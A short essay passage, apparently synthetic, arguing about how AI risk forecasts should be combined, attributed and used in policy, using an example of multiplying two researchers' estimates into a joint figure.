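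The two sides disagree less about publishing forecasts than about using them in policy. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want forecasters to stop publishing, but they want a clear account of the process and evidence behind each forecast. By that standard, the product of two people's estimates is worse than either estimate. Greenblatt can explain the 25% and Shlegeris can explain the 35%, but neither can explain the joint risk of 8.75% to a policymaker unless he accepts both numbers. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, the product couldn't be used to justify a law, and could be published only with the reasons for each estimate and for combining them.

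Karger's defense gives a reader more reason to publish a number, but only if someone believes that number. If a reader attributes 8.75% to Shlegeris and he would say 3%, the debate starts from a position that no one holds. Publishing the two estimates separately, with their authors, dates and definitions, avoids this and lets others see exactly where they disagree. The reader can also include the product, labeled as their own calculation, and state the assumption it needs.

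Even if both men accepted the product, a government couldn't choose a policy from it alone, because officials also need to know how much the policy would change the risk. Another reader raised this point under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. To estimate the change, officials would have to ask Shlegeris and Greenblatt for both estimates twice, once assuming the policy is in place and once assuming it isn't.
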